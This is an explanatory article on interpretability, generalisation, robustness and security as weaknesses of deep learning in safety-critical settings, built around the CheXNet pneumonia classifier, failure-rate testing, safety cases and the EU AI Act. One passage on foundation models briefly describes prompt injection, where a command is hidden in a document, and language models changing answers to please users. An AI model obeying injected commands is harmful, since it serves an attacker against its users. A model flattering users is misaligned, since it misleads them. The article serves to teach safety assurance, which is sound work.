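# Interpretability, generalisation, robustness and security: four weaknesses of deep learning in high-stakes use

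## What do the four words mean for a deep learning system?

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses deep neural networks, which are models with many layers of simple numerical units. A computer sets a network's weights (adjustable numbers) by training it on examples. In 2012 a network named AlexNet recognised objects in photographs far better than any earlier method, and engineers have since applied deep learning to areas such as medical scans, self-driving vehicles and aircraft electronics. People repeatedly raise four shortcomings when they ask whether such systems are fit for work in which a mistake can injure or kill. It is hard to find out why a network produced a given output (interpretability). A network may do worse on cases unlike its training data (generalisation). Small disturbances of the input can change the output (robustness), and people may attack the system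 on purpose (security).

These four terms are often grouped together, but the grouping has no official standing. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards institute, also lists privacy, fairness and accountability. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US consensus study, adds a model's ability to quantify its own uncertainty.

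### How a network learns from labelled X-rays

A chest X-ray network gives a concrete example of what the four words mean. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a 121-layer network to estimate the probability of pneumonia from a single frontal X-ray. The network is old by the standards of the field, but simple enough to follow from end to end.

To a computer, a greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, typically from 0 to 255. *A primer on deep learning and convolutional neural networks for clinicians* (Lloret Iglesias, Sanz Bellón and colleagues, 2021) describes how a network processes them. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. In a convolutional network, the type used here, the weights form small filters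 that slide across the image and produce high values where the image matches them, such as at a vertical edge. Early layers detect lines and dots, and deeper ones detect shapes more specific to the task. CheXNet takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability of pneumonia.

The network learns its filters from labelled examples instead of having them written by hand. Rajpurkar and colleagues used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, in which software had extracted labels for up to fourteen conditions from radiology reports. Images with pneumonia among their labels counted as positive and all the rest as negative. The network therefore learned to reproduce the software's interpretation of radiologists' reports, including any errors in either.

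A loss function turns each mistake into a number. For a yes-or-no question the usual choice is cross-entropy. If the network's output is *p*, the loss is −log *p* for a positive image and −log(1 − *p*) for a negative one. A positive image that gets 0.9 costs about 0.11; one that gets 0.1 costs about 2.30, so confident mistakes are the expensive ones. Training tries to make the average loss over the *n* training examples as small as possible:

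$$R_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label (1 for pneumonia, 0 for none), $f$ the network and $\ell$ the loss on one example. Rajpurkar and colleagues also multiplied the loss on positive images by the share of negatives in the training set, and the loss on negative images by the share of positives. If 5 of every 100 images were positive, the multipliers would be 0.95 and 0.05, and the two groups would have equal total weight. Without a correction like this, a network can keep its average loss low by assigning nearly every image a low probability of pneumonia.

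Gradient descent minimises the loss in small steps. For each weight, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. CheXNet's training updated the weights after every batch of 16 images and made the steps ten times smaller whenever progress stalled.

### What a test score measures

A low training loss is weak evidence that a network will be useful. The textbook chapter *Generalization*, from Dive into Deep Learning, points out that deep networks can fit even randomly assigned labels. A network that has only memorised its examples will do badly on new ones, so developers hold some data back from training. For the pneumonia task, Rajpurkar and colleagues trained on 98,637 images, used 6,351 to choose among versions of the model (the validation set) and kept 420 for the final test. No patient appeared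 in more than one set, which matters because two X-rays of the same chest look alike.

What a developer would really like to know is the average loss over all the cases the network will ever meet:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell\big(f(x),\, y\big)\big]$$

$P$ is the distribution of cases. For X-rays, it covers the mix of patients and illnesses, the machines, how staff position patients, and the habits of whoever supplies the labels. Nobody can compute $R$, so the average loss on the test set serves as an estimate. This works if future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases and each case is drawn independently. Textbooks call this same-distribution assumption "IID" (independent and identically distributed). Dive into Deep Learning concludes that if it fails, we can't infer anything about performance on new data without assuming something about how the old and new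 distributions relate. The National Academies say that statistical guarantees on a network's loss exist but rest on assumptions that real deployments violate.

This problem is different from ordinary statistical uncertainty. CheXNet's main result was an F1 score of 0.435, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.387 to 0.481. That interval accounts for the chance involved in drawing 420 images from one collection, but not for a change of collection. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that when researchers move from one dataset to another, the ranking of models tends to hold but the accuracy figures do not, even when the datasets are similar. This is reassuring for someone choosing between two models, but less useful to a hospital that needs to know how many cases of pneumonia it will miss.

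### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Medical studies seldom report loss. They report how often the model was right about the sick and about the healthy. Suppose that 1,000 people have X-rays, 50 of them have pneumonia, and the network flags every image to which it gives a probability above 0.5:

| | Pneumonia (50) | No pneumonia (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 |

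Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the network flags, which is 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it doesn't flag, which is 855 of 950, or 90%. Accuracy alone would be misleading here, because a program that flagged nobody would be right 95% of the time but find no pneumonia.

Only 40 of the 135 people flagged, about 30%, are ill. This share, the precision, depends on the population as well as on the network. In a hospital where 200 of every 1,000 patients had pneumonia, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 160 correct flags and 80 false ones, so two-thirds of the flags would be correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and is 0.43 for the table above. The four radiologists in the CheXNet study averaged an F1 of 0.387 when Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each against the labels of the others, a sign of how much experts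 disagree about pneumonia on X-rays. The radiologists also worked without the patient's history and the side-view image, which they would often have in a clinic.

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the network catches more pneumonia but raises more false alarms. AUC (the area under the curve that plots this trade-off) summarises performance across all cut-offs. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. For example, if two patients with pneumonia score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. The sick patient scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. A version of CheXNet that covered all fourteen conditions reached an AUC of 0.768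 for pneumonia and 0.916 for hernia.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the example were halved, the AUC would stay at 0.83, but the network would flag nobody at a cut-off of 0.5. A model can therefore keep a good AUC in a new place and still need a new cut-off before anyone can use it.

### Four questions about one network

Imagine that CheXNet gives a patient's X-ray a probability of 0.9. A doctor might first want to know why. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can find that out, correctly. CheXNet comes with a partial answer, a heat map. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, $f_k$, grids that record where in the image each learned feature occurs. The final layer attaches a weight $w_k$ to each one, and the heat map is the weighted sum

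$$M = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

stretched to the size of the X-ray and laid over it. This is a post hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after training. A bright patch over the lower left lung tells the doctor where the influential pixels were. It leaves open what about them mattered, whether cloudy lung tissue or something else in the same spot. The National Academies describe the general difficulty in similar terms: networks plainly extract informative features, but it is hard to determine how those features are defined.

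Generalisation is how well a model performs on cases outside its training data, including cases from other places and times. It matters to a manager at another hospital, who needs to know whether the network will work there. CheXNet was tested on patients it had not seen in training, but their X-rays came from the same collection as the training images. A second hospital may have different scanners, different settings and sicker patients. Any such difference between the training data and the data in use is called a distribution shift. Lloret Iglesias and colleagues warn that deep networks are very sensitive to these shifts because they tend to rely on superfluous correlations, or shortcuts. External validation checks generalisation directly by testing the model on data from an institution that supplied none of the training data.

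Robustness is how far a model's output stays correct when something disturbs its input. If the patient moved slightly or the image is grainy, for example, the output of a model that isn't robust might drop from 0.9 to 0.2. The disturbance may be accidental, such as blur, or the worst possible one, as in an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model fail. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that a claim that a model is robust has to specify what should stay stable, under which changes, over what range of them, and within what tolerance. "AUC falls by no more than 0.02 when brightness varies by 10%" would qualify. The acceptable tolerance depends on the job, and they allow much less of it for a clinical tool than for a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

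The last question, whether somebody could make the system fail on purpose, is about security, which means protecting the data, the model and its outputs against people who want the system to fail or leak information. NIST calls a system secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. It lists common concerns including adversarial examples, data poisoning (corrupting training data so that the trained model misbehaves) and theft of the model or its training data. Answering the question requires a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, because a stranger on the internet and a technician with access to the image archive pose different problems.

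### Where the words overlap

Generalisation is how well a network performs on new cases, while robustness is how well it performs when its inputs are disturbed. A network could perform well on clean X-rays from ten hospitals and still change its answer when a little noise is added to one of them. Another might perform well on noisy images from the hospital that supplied its training data but do poorly on patients from a different hospital.

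Robustness is a property of the model, whereas security concerns a whole system facing an adversary. Robustness to altered pixels does not help if an intruder swaps two patients' files, and a fragile network in a well-guarded hospital may go wrong on a blurred scan without ever being attacked. Adversarial examples involve both robustness and security, because an attacker needs a model whose output can be flipped by a tiny change to the pixels and enough access to the system to make that change.

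Authors disagree on these boundaries. NIST's framework has a single entry for "robustness or generalizability", defined as the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances. It separates explainability (how a system arrived at a decision) from interpretability (why it did so and what the output means to the user). Freiesleben and Grote count distribution shift as a matter of robustness and keep "generalisation" for new cases from the same distribution. They consider generalisation in this sense necessary but not sufficient for robustness. In learning theory, *Robustness and Generalization* (2010) calls a learning algorithm robust if its error on a test case is close to its error on a similar training case, and proves that a weak form of this property is necessary and sufficient for generalisation.

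Medical research also uses "robustness" in several senses. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 publications and found eight concepts of robustness, including robustness to noisy inputs, missing data, wrong labels, data from other institutions and adversarial attacks. This ambiguity does the least harm when a study names the change it tested, because "AUC at a second hospital" and "AUC after added noise" are different measurements even if both are reported as robustness.

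### High-stakes and safety-critical use

Engineers had terms for dangerous machinery long before deep learning. The National Academies call a system safety-critical if a breakdown or fault could physically injure people or damage property or the environment. Their examples include flight controls, train brakes, reactor shutdown systems, ventilators, radiation therapy machines and diagnostic imaging. In this tradition, safety is a matter of degree. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system is safe when its risk is below what society will tolerate in that setting.

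High-stakes use is a looser term for any use in which a wrong output can injure or kill someone or cause comparable loss. It depends on how a model is used, not on the model itself. CheXNet could sort an old research archive without endangering anybody, but the same model could contribute to a death if an emergency department used it to help decide who goes home. The term also covers chatbots that advise patients or clinicians, which the National Academies' committee left outside its main focus while acknowledging that their failures can cause harm.

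### Single-task classifiers and foundation models

CheXNet does one job, with a fixed kind of input and a fixed set of possible answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues started with weights from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and adjusted them for X-rays. Foundation models take this idea much further. Developers first train a very large network on internet-scale text, images or both, usually by having it predict one part of the data from the rest, such as the next word of a sentence from the words before it. The average-loss formula still applies, with the missing word in place of a doctor's label. A second phase of training then fits the model to particular tasks. The National Academies give as examples the GPT models, which generate text, and CLIP, which relates text to images.

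All four questions apply to these models, but are harder to pose. When the output is a paragraph, someone has to decide what counts as a correct answer before anyone can calculate sensitivity. When the training data cover almost every subject, it is hard to tell which cases lie outside them, and so to recognise a distribution shift. At the end of 2024, the committee judged that the size of the models and their training data had made it virtually impossible to explain their outputs. Large language models also fail in ways that an X-ray classifier cannot. They can produce fluent false statements, or change an answer to suit what the user seems to want. Because they receive both instructions and data as text, an attacker can also hide a command in a document that the model processes, a technique known as prompt injection.

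## Why are the four taken together as grounds for caution?

Every component fails sometimes, as do doctors and pilots, but with deep networks it is particularly hard to establish beforehand how often they will fail and on which cases. Engineers treat this as a problem of assurance, which means confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system is safe enough for its use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) ties that confidence to a defined scope and to the system's whole lifecycle. Evidence that a network is safe in one hospital this year is therefore not yet evidence that it is safe in another hospital, or in the same one in five years.

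Manufacturers of dangerous equipment usually present their evidence in a safety case. They start with a top claim, for example that a network is safe enough to sort chest X-rays in a particular emergency department, and divide it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that somebody can check. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) sets out a structure of this kind for deep networks.

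Broadly, evidence that a component is safe can come from testing it, inspecting how it works, proving a limit on its worst behaviour, or keeping away people who would make it fail. Each of the four weaknesses undermines one of these sources of evidence. If a network generalises poorly, its test results may not hold where people use it. If nobody can interpret it, inspection reveals little. If it isn't robust, there is no useful limit on its worst behaviour. Attackers can also reach it through the inputs it is meant to process. Engineers routinely use one kind of evidence to make up for a shortage of another, so any one of these weaknesses would be easier to accept without the other three.

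### How much testing would be enough?

Suppose that a network gets *n* independent test cases right without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a flawless run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 cases without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. CheXNet's final test had 420 images, so at that confidence level a perfect score would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 0.7%. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion (10⁻⁹) takes about 3 billion trials without a failure, which is about 27,000 times the number of X-rays in the collection that supplied CheXNet's data.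 A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion trials.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from safety engineering, where the National Academies describe it as a common baseline for safety-critical systems that contain an algorithm. They contrast it with the 97.0% accuracy of what they call today's best image-recognition program on ImageNet, and conclude that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

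The gap is real, but the comparison is rough. The accuracy figure comes from a 2019 paper on a network called EfficientNet and counts an image as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. Its single best guess was right 84.3% of the time. The units also differ, since an accuracy of 97.0% means three errors per 100 images, whereas engineers usually set a target such as 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation or per mission. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, of which a network with a 3% error rate would misread about 1,080. If every misread picture caused an accident, the network could misread only about 3 in 100 trillion pictures to meet an hourly target of 10⁻⁹. In practice most such errors are harmless, because the next picture may correct the last one, and a car does not need to tell two breeds of dog apart, as ImageNet requires. Converting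 one figure into the other requires knowing which errors lead to harm and how they cluster in time.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, works through the same difficulty for ordinary software. Its example is a flight system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure, and the first failure among 10,000 copies running side by side would still take 114 years. Removing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement helps little. When Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to six experimental programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

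Butler and Finelli's results are much less bleak for systems that act rarely. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. An X-ray classifier is similar, since a computer can quickly run it on an archive of old images. Deciding whether each answer was right is the slow part, as they note for testing in general. For X-rays, radiologists have to make that judgement, and they disagree with one another.

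Medical uses also rarely require a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Zhao and colleagues measure safety by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. They cite 10⁻⁴ as a bound for the strictest level of an industrial safety standard. By the rule above, 30,000 failure-free cases would support that figure, which makes for a large but possible study. A hospital that only wanted software as good as its radiologists could use fewer cases, but would have to allow some errors in the test.

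The number of test cases needed is therefore a decisive obstacle for a car or an aircraft, but often not in a clinic. The other obstacle, which applies everywhere, is that the 3/*n* rule relies on the IID assumption from the previous section. If each wrong answer has a loss of 1 and each right answer a loss of 0, the expected loss *R* is the probability of failure on demand. This probability changes with the mix of cases, so 30,000 successes at one hospital give no 95% bound for another. Zhao and colleagues describe changes in the conditions of use as a major challenge for every safety argument based on field testing, and more test cases from the old conditions do not solve it.

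### What inspection would add

The NASA calculation applies to conventional software as much as to neural networks, yet aircraft have flown under software control for decades. Regulators accept that software largely on evidence about how engineers built and checked it. Engineers write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and review that code. Zhao and colleagues interpret this work as a way to gain confidence that the software has no relevant faults, a claim that testing alone could never support.

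Little in a deep network can be reviewed in this way. Its equivalent of code is a set of weights, and no group of them corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise pneumonia in children". According to the National Academies, the specification of a learned component is in effect its set of training examples. A collection of X-rays gives examples of the task but doesn't define it, and a network may learn shortcuts from them that have no stable link to the disease.

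Inspecting a network could reduce the testing it needs. Suppose an assessor's only worry is that the network uses a shortcut that would make it fail on one case in 1,000. The assessor initially thinks this is 90% likely, then watches the network pass 5,000 tests in a row. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it uses the shortcut falls to 5.7%. A second assessor, who inspected the network before testing, starts at 10%, and the same results lower that to 0.07%. The first assessor would need to see about 9,400 passes in a row to become as confident as the second.

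Zhao and colleagues propose a more careful version of this reasoning. Because an assessor rarely has enough evidence to give a probability to every possible failure rate, their method requires only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁴, and then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs that fits it. The initial confidence comes from evidence about how developers collected the data, trained the network and verified its behaviour, and a record of successful use then adds to it. The method still assumes that cases are independent and that conditions of use do not change, and it cannot correct for unjustified initial confidence.

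Inspection can also reveal problems that a test misses. If the test images contain the same shortcut as the training images, the network will pass for the wrong reason. Participants in a US workshop reported in *Science of Safe AI* (2025) argued that a model that makes correct predictions for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. This is too strong for a system used only on cases like those in its test, where a reliable shortcut does no damage. It is more persuasive where conditions change, because the reason for an answer then determines whether it will stay correct.

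### Worst cases and attackers

Engineers seldom test every condition that a machine will meet. They rely on knowing how it behaves between the tested points. If a beam bears ten tonnes, for example, it will also bear nine. It is unsafe to make the same kind of inference about a neural network. Testing every possible input is impossible, since the number of different greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 120,000 digits. If a tiny change to a correctly classified image can produce an error, a successful test is little evidence that the network will classify even the most similar untested images correctly.

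A mathematical proof could fill in the space between tests. As Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, explain, verification takes a precisely stated property and either proves that a network has it or produces a counterexample. A typical property is local robustness. For an image *x*, a distance *d* and a classifier *f* that outputs a label, it holds if

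$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le d$$

One such proof covers every possible disturbance within the distance *d*, which no amount of sampling can do. But it applies only to the surroundings of a single image, and if the network was wrong about that image, the proof shows that it gives the same wrong answer everywhere within that distance. Zhao and colleagues consider such results useful evidence for low-level claims but insufficient to justify the safety of a whole system.

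Verification also requires a great deal of computation. In 2018 Huang and colleagues found that it either worked only on small networks or gave approximate answers, and seven years later *Science of Safe AI* still described serious problems of scale. It also noted that many properties that matter in practice have no mathematical form, a limit that faster computers would not remove. An engineer can define a distance between two grids of pixels, but nobody has a formula for the set of all pictures that show a pedestrian in the rain.

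Trying to break a network takes less work than proving that it has a given property. A successful attack demonstrates a fault, but a failed one does not prove that the network has none, because a better attack may succeed later. For this reason, Huang and colleagues do not accept attack and defence techniques as direct evidence for certification.

The 3/*n* rule also does not hold under attack, because it gives the failure rate on cases that arrive by chance, whereas an attacker chooses the case. If one input in a billion makes a network fail and somebody can find that input, the failure rate during the attack may be close to 100%. Engineers could ignore this possibility if they were sure of keeping attackers out, as a railway does by locking its signalling equipment in a guarded room. Deep networks still need locks and passwords, but these do not control everything the network takes in.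 A car's camera records whatever people have put on the street, and a language model may read documents that strangers wrote.

### Can the rest of the system compensate?

The argument so far concerns the network by itself, but patients and passengers depend on a whole system. Engineers have long built reliable machines from unreliable parts. The National Academies accept that learned components will never be perfect, and say the task is to design systems that meet the target even though the individual components can't. Their suggestions include fault detectors, and radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) for when the camera fails. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) likewise uses diversity and several layers of defence to reduce the trust needed in any one learned component.

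This is the best reply to the argument for caution, but its strength depends on whether the parts fail independently. If a camera misses 3% of obstacles and a radar independently misses 3%, both miss the same obstacle 0.09% of the time. Six such sensors would together miss fewer than one obstacle in a billion. But if something like heavy snow can make all six fail at once, the extra sensors add little when they are most needed.

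Butler and Finelli show how much the estimated risk depends on assuming that failures are independent. They consider three versions of a program that vote on each answer, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. Each version fails once in a million runs and runs once a second. If failures are independent, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, Knight and Leveson had people separately write 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. Simultaneous errors were far more common than independence would predict.

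A modest test also cannot settle whether the versions fail independently. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, the versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than independence implies. A century of testing would most likely reveal no such failure. Zhao and colleagues raise the same concern about backup channels for neural networks, since a case that is hard for one channel is likely to be hard for another.

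A simpler backup may serve better than a second network. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a vehicle design in which separate "guards" monitor a sensor that uses machine learning. A guard could be a fixed rule that stops the vehicle when an object is closer than its braking distance. The guards need more assurance than the sensor, so they do not use machine learning, which might make their behaviour impossible to verify. They must also be separate enough from the sensor that no single fault disables both. Engineers can then use a network they do not fully trust, provided that they can write a safe rule to put around it, but there is no equally simple rule for catching a missed pneumonia.

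Another design hands over to a simpler model or a person when the network's confidence is low. This works only if confidence drops on inputs the network cannot handle reliably. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) reports that deep networks tend to overestimate their confidence, especially on data unlike their training data. The fallback may therefore fail to trigger in unfamiliar conditions. To make such a handover dependable, the National Academies ask for research on measuring uncertainty for each input and detecting inputs outside a model's competence.

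In medicine, the fallback is usually a clinician. In the previous section's example, the network missed 10 of 50 patients with pneumonia. If a radiologist reads every image separately and also misses 20%, independently of the network, the two together miss only 2 of the 50. False alarms, however, rise from 95 to about 180 if the radiologist's specificity is also 90%. If the radiologist always accepts the network's answer, all 10 misses remain. Human review thus protects patients to the extent that the reviewer forms a separate judgement or can tell when the network's is unsound.

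The National Academies point out that this use of human review departs from usual safety engineering practice. Medical imaging software commonly advises a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient, while many safety-critical fields expect the manufacturer to show, before deployment, that a system is safe without human intervention. A hospital has good reason to be less strict than a maker of aircraft controls, because a radiologist has minutes to reconsider an image while a flight computer must act in a fraction of a second. That reason weakens as software begins to decide which images the radiologist sees.

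### Who put the weaknesses together?

People who approached deep learning with different problems in mind have produced lists much like this one. Huang and colleagues started from certification. Their survey covered 202 papers, most published after 2017, under the headings of verification, testing, adversarial attack and defence, and interpretability. It was organised around the formula "Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation", an idea borrowed from the car and aviation industries. A manufacturer first shows an authority that a product behaves correctly, and if the product later does something unexpected, investigators must be able to explain it. Two of the survey's four headings are methods of gathering evidence rather than properties of a network, and distribution shift appears only among the future challenges.

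Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020), of Tsinghua University, reached a similar list from learning theory. *Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence*, written in Chinese, identifies three assumptions under which a network's learned function would converge on the true one: the choice of network and loss function is independent of the data, the examples are very numerous, and they are complete and free of noise. Real data don't meet the third assumption, so the network generalises less well. The researchers attribute the other weaknesses to the network's black-box character, because it learns recurring fragments of images instead of meaningful parts.

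Zhang and colleagues give two examples. One network correctly labelled a photograph of the Alps with 94.39% confidence, but after the team added noise too faint for a person to notice, it labelled the picture "dog" with 99.99% confidence. In a second network, a unit that responded to part of a bird's head responded just as strongly to similar-looking fragments in altered pictures of people, beer bottles and horses, which the network then classified as birds. These examples make the explanation plausible but don't show how much of the general problem it accounts for. The explanation also supports the researchers' own aim of combining networks with explicit knowledge.

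The National Academies start from existing safety standards, which they say require components to be "interpretable, traceable, highly accurate, and robust". That phrase omits security, although they list malicious attacks among the risks elsewhere. They attribute part of the gap between machine learning and these standards to culture. Machine learning researchers have concentrated on the average performance of single components, while safety engineers model whole systems and study how they fail. Average performance is a poor guide to safety because accidents are rare and so have little effect on the average. The committee proposes a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields.

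Other lists are longer. Houben and colleagues, who come largely from German carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, cover all four weaknesses and add several practical concerns. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) calls for proof that a system is controllable, meaning that it does only what people expect of it. The table compares the headings or properties in five of the lists.

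| List | Closest to the four weaknesses | Other entries |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Adversarial attack and defence; interpretability | Verification; testing |
| Houben and colleagues | Dataset optimisation; robust training; adversarial attacks; interpretability | Uncertainty; aggregation of several outputs; verification; architecture; model compression |
| Zhao and colleagues | Reliability; robustness; interpretability | Fairness; privacy |
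| National Academies (research aims) | Traceability and explanation; competence modelling; robustness | Uncertainty quantification |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Valid and reliable; secure and resilient; explainable and interpretable | Safe; accountable and transparent; privacy-enhanced; fair |

The additions reflect what each group needed. Car engineers include compression because a network in a vehicle must respond almost instantly on a small computer. Uncertainty appears in the two lists that focus most on building complete systems, where a fallback needs a signal to trigger it. Fairness and privacy protect people whose harm may not show up in an average. A network could meet a strict overall failure rate and still fail often for a small group of patients, so fairness is arguably part of the safety argument.

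The engineers' survey by Houben and colleagues gives one reason to treat the weaknesses together, whatever the exact list. They observe that most available remedies address only one shortcoming, and conclude that the safety argument for a complex system will often need several remedies.

### The four as duties in European law

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements covering much of this list for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical devices. As adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, along with known circumstances that could affect them. These requirements demand less than interpretability in the sense used here, because a hospital could receive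 a full account of how well a system performs and under what conditions, yet still be unable to find out why it flagged a particular patient.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. It lists backup plans and other forms of redundancy as ways to achieve robustness, and it requires providers to address attacks including data poisoning and adversarial examples. Neither article mentions generalisation. The nearest provisions are the duty of consistent performance and a separate article on data, which requires providers to take account of the geographical and functional setting where people will use the system. The Act also gives no number for an "appropriate" level, and the technical standards meant to supply the detail are late.

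That delay has postponed the duties themselves. Articles 13 and 15 were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, confirms that medical devices belong to the later group. Neither article applies yet. The transparency rules that the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* marks as starting in August 2026 are those of Article 50, which mainly concern telling people that they are dealing with an AI system or with synthetic content.

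Under the amended rules, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A diagnostic network launched in early 2028 and sold only to private clinics could therefore stay on the European market indefinitely without falling under Article 13 or 15, though medical device law would still apply.

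## Why does a model that works in one hospital do worse in another?

A network may be less accurate at a second hospital than it was in testing, because patients, machines and labelling habits differ. How much accuracy it loses depends on what has changed and on whether it learned signs of the disease or features specific to the first hospital.

### What changes between hospitals

There are two ways to write the probability of meeting an image *x* together with a label *y*:

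$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) sorts distribution shifts into covariate, label, conditional and concept shift. These are usually defined as changes in $P(x)$, $P(y)$, $P(x \mid y)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ respectively.

A change of patients alters $P(x)$, the distribution of inputs. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that detects neck fractures on CT scans. On a new group of older trauma patients, its sensitivity was almost unchanged (86%, against 85% before), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. This may be because older patients' necks look more like fractured ones even when they are intact.

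A change of prevalence alters $P(y)$. If nothing else changes, the network still ranks patients correctly, but its probabilities are wrong. When prevalence moves from π to π′, the corrected probability *p*′ follows from the old one, *p*:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If an X-ray has a 50% probability of showing pneumonia in a hospital where 34.2% of images show it, a similar X-ray has only a 2.3% probability in a hospital where the rate is 1.2%. A hospital that knows its own rate can adjust the model's probabilities to match, without retraining the model.

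Equipment changes how a given disease appears in an image, $P(x \mid y)$. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* (Missaoui, Saadaoui and colleagues, 2026) lists settings that change measured features, such as tube voltage, slice thickness and image reconstruction for CT, and magnetic field strength for MRI. Measurements of brightness and texture are affected most, while measurements of shape are more stable.

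Differences in labelling change $P(y \mid x)$. If one hospital identifies sepsis from billing codes and another from laboratory results, two identical patients can get different labels, and no single model can match both. Any of these changes can also happen over time in a hospital that keeps the same model, for example when it replaces a scanner or a new virus arrives.

### How a network learns the hospital instead of the disease

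The best-known demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet and tested it across three hospital systems. They used 158,323 chest X-rays: the 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that CheXNet had used, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. Only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of Indiana's were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 34.2% of Mount Sinai's.

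These percentages reflect several kinds of shift. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labelling software also counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser standard than the other two sites used.

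A network trained on the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images can lower its loss by identifying which hospital each image came from. If it predicts the pooled rate of pneumonia, 10.3%, for every image, its average cross-entropy loss is 0.331. If it predicts each hospital's own rate instead, the loss falls by about a third, to 0.224, without using any information about the patient's lungs. Identifying the hospital has the same effect on training as detecting cloudy lung tissue, in that both lower the loss, so the network will tend to use the hospital if the image reveals it.

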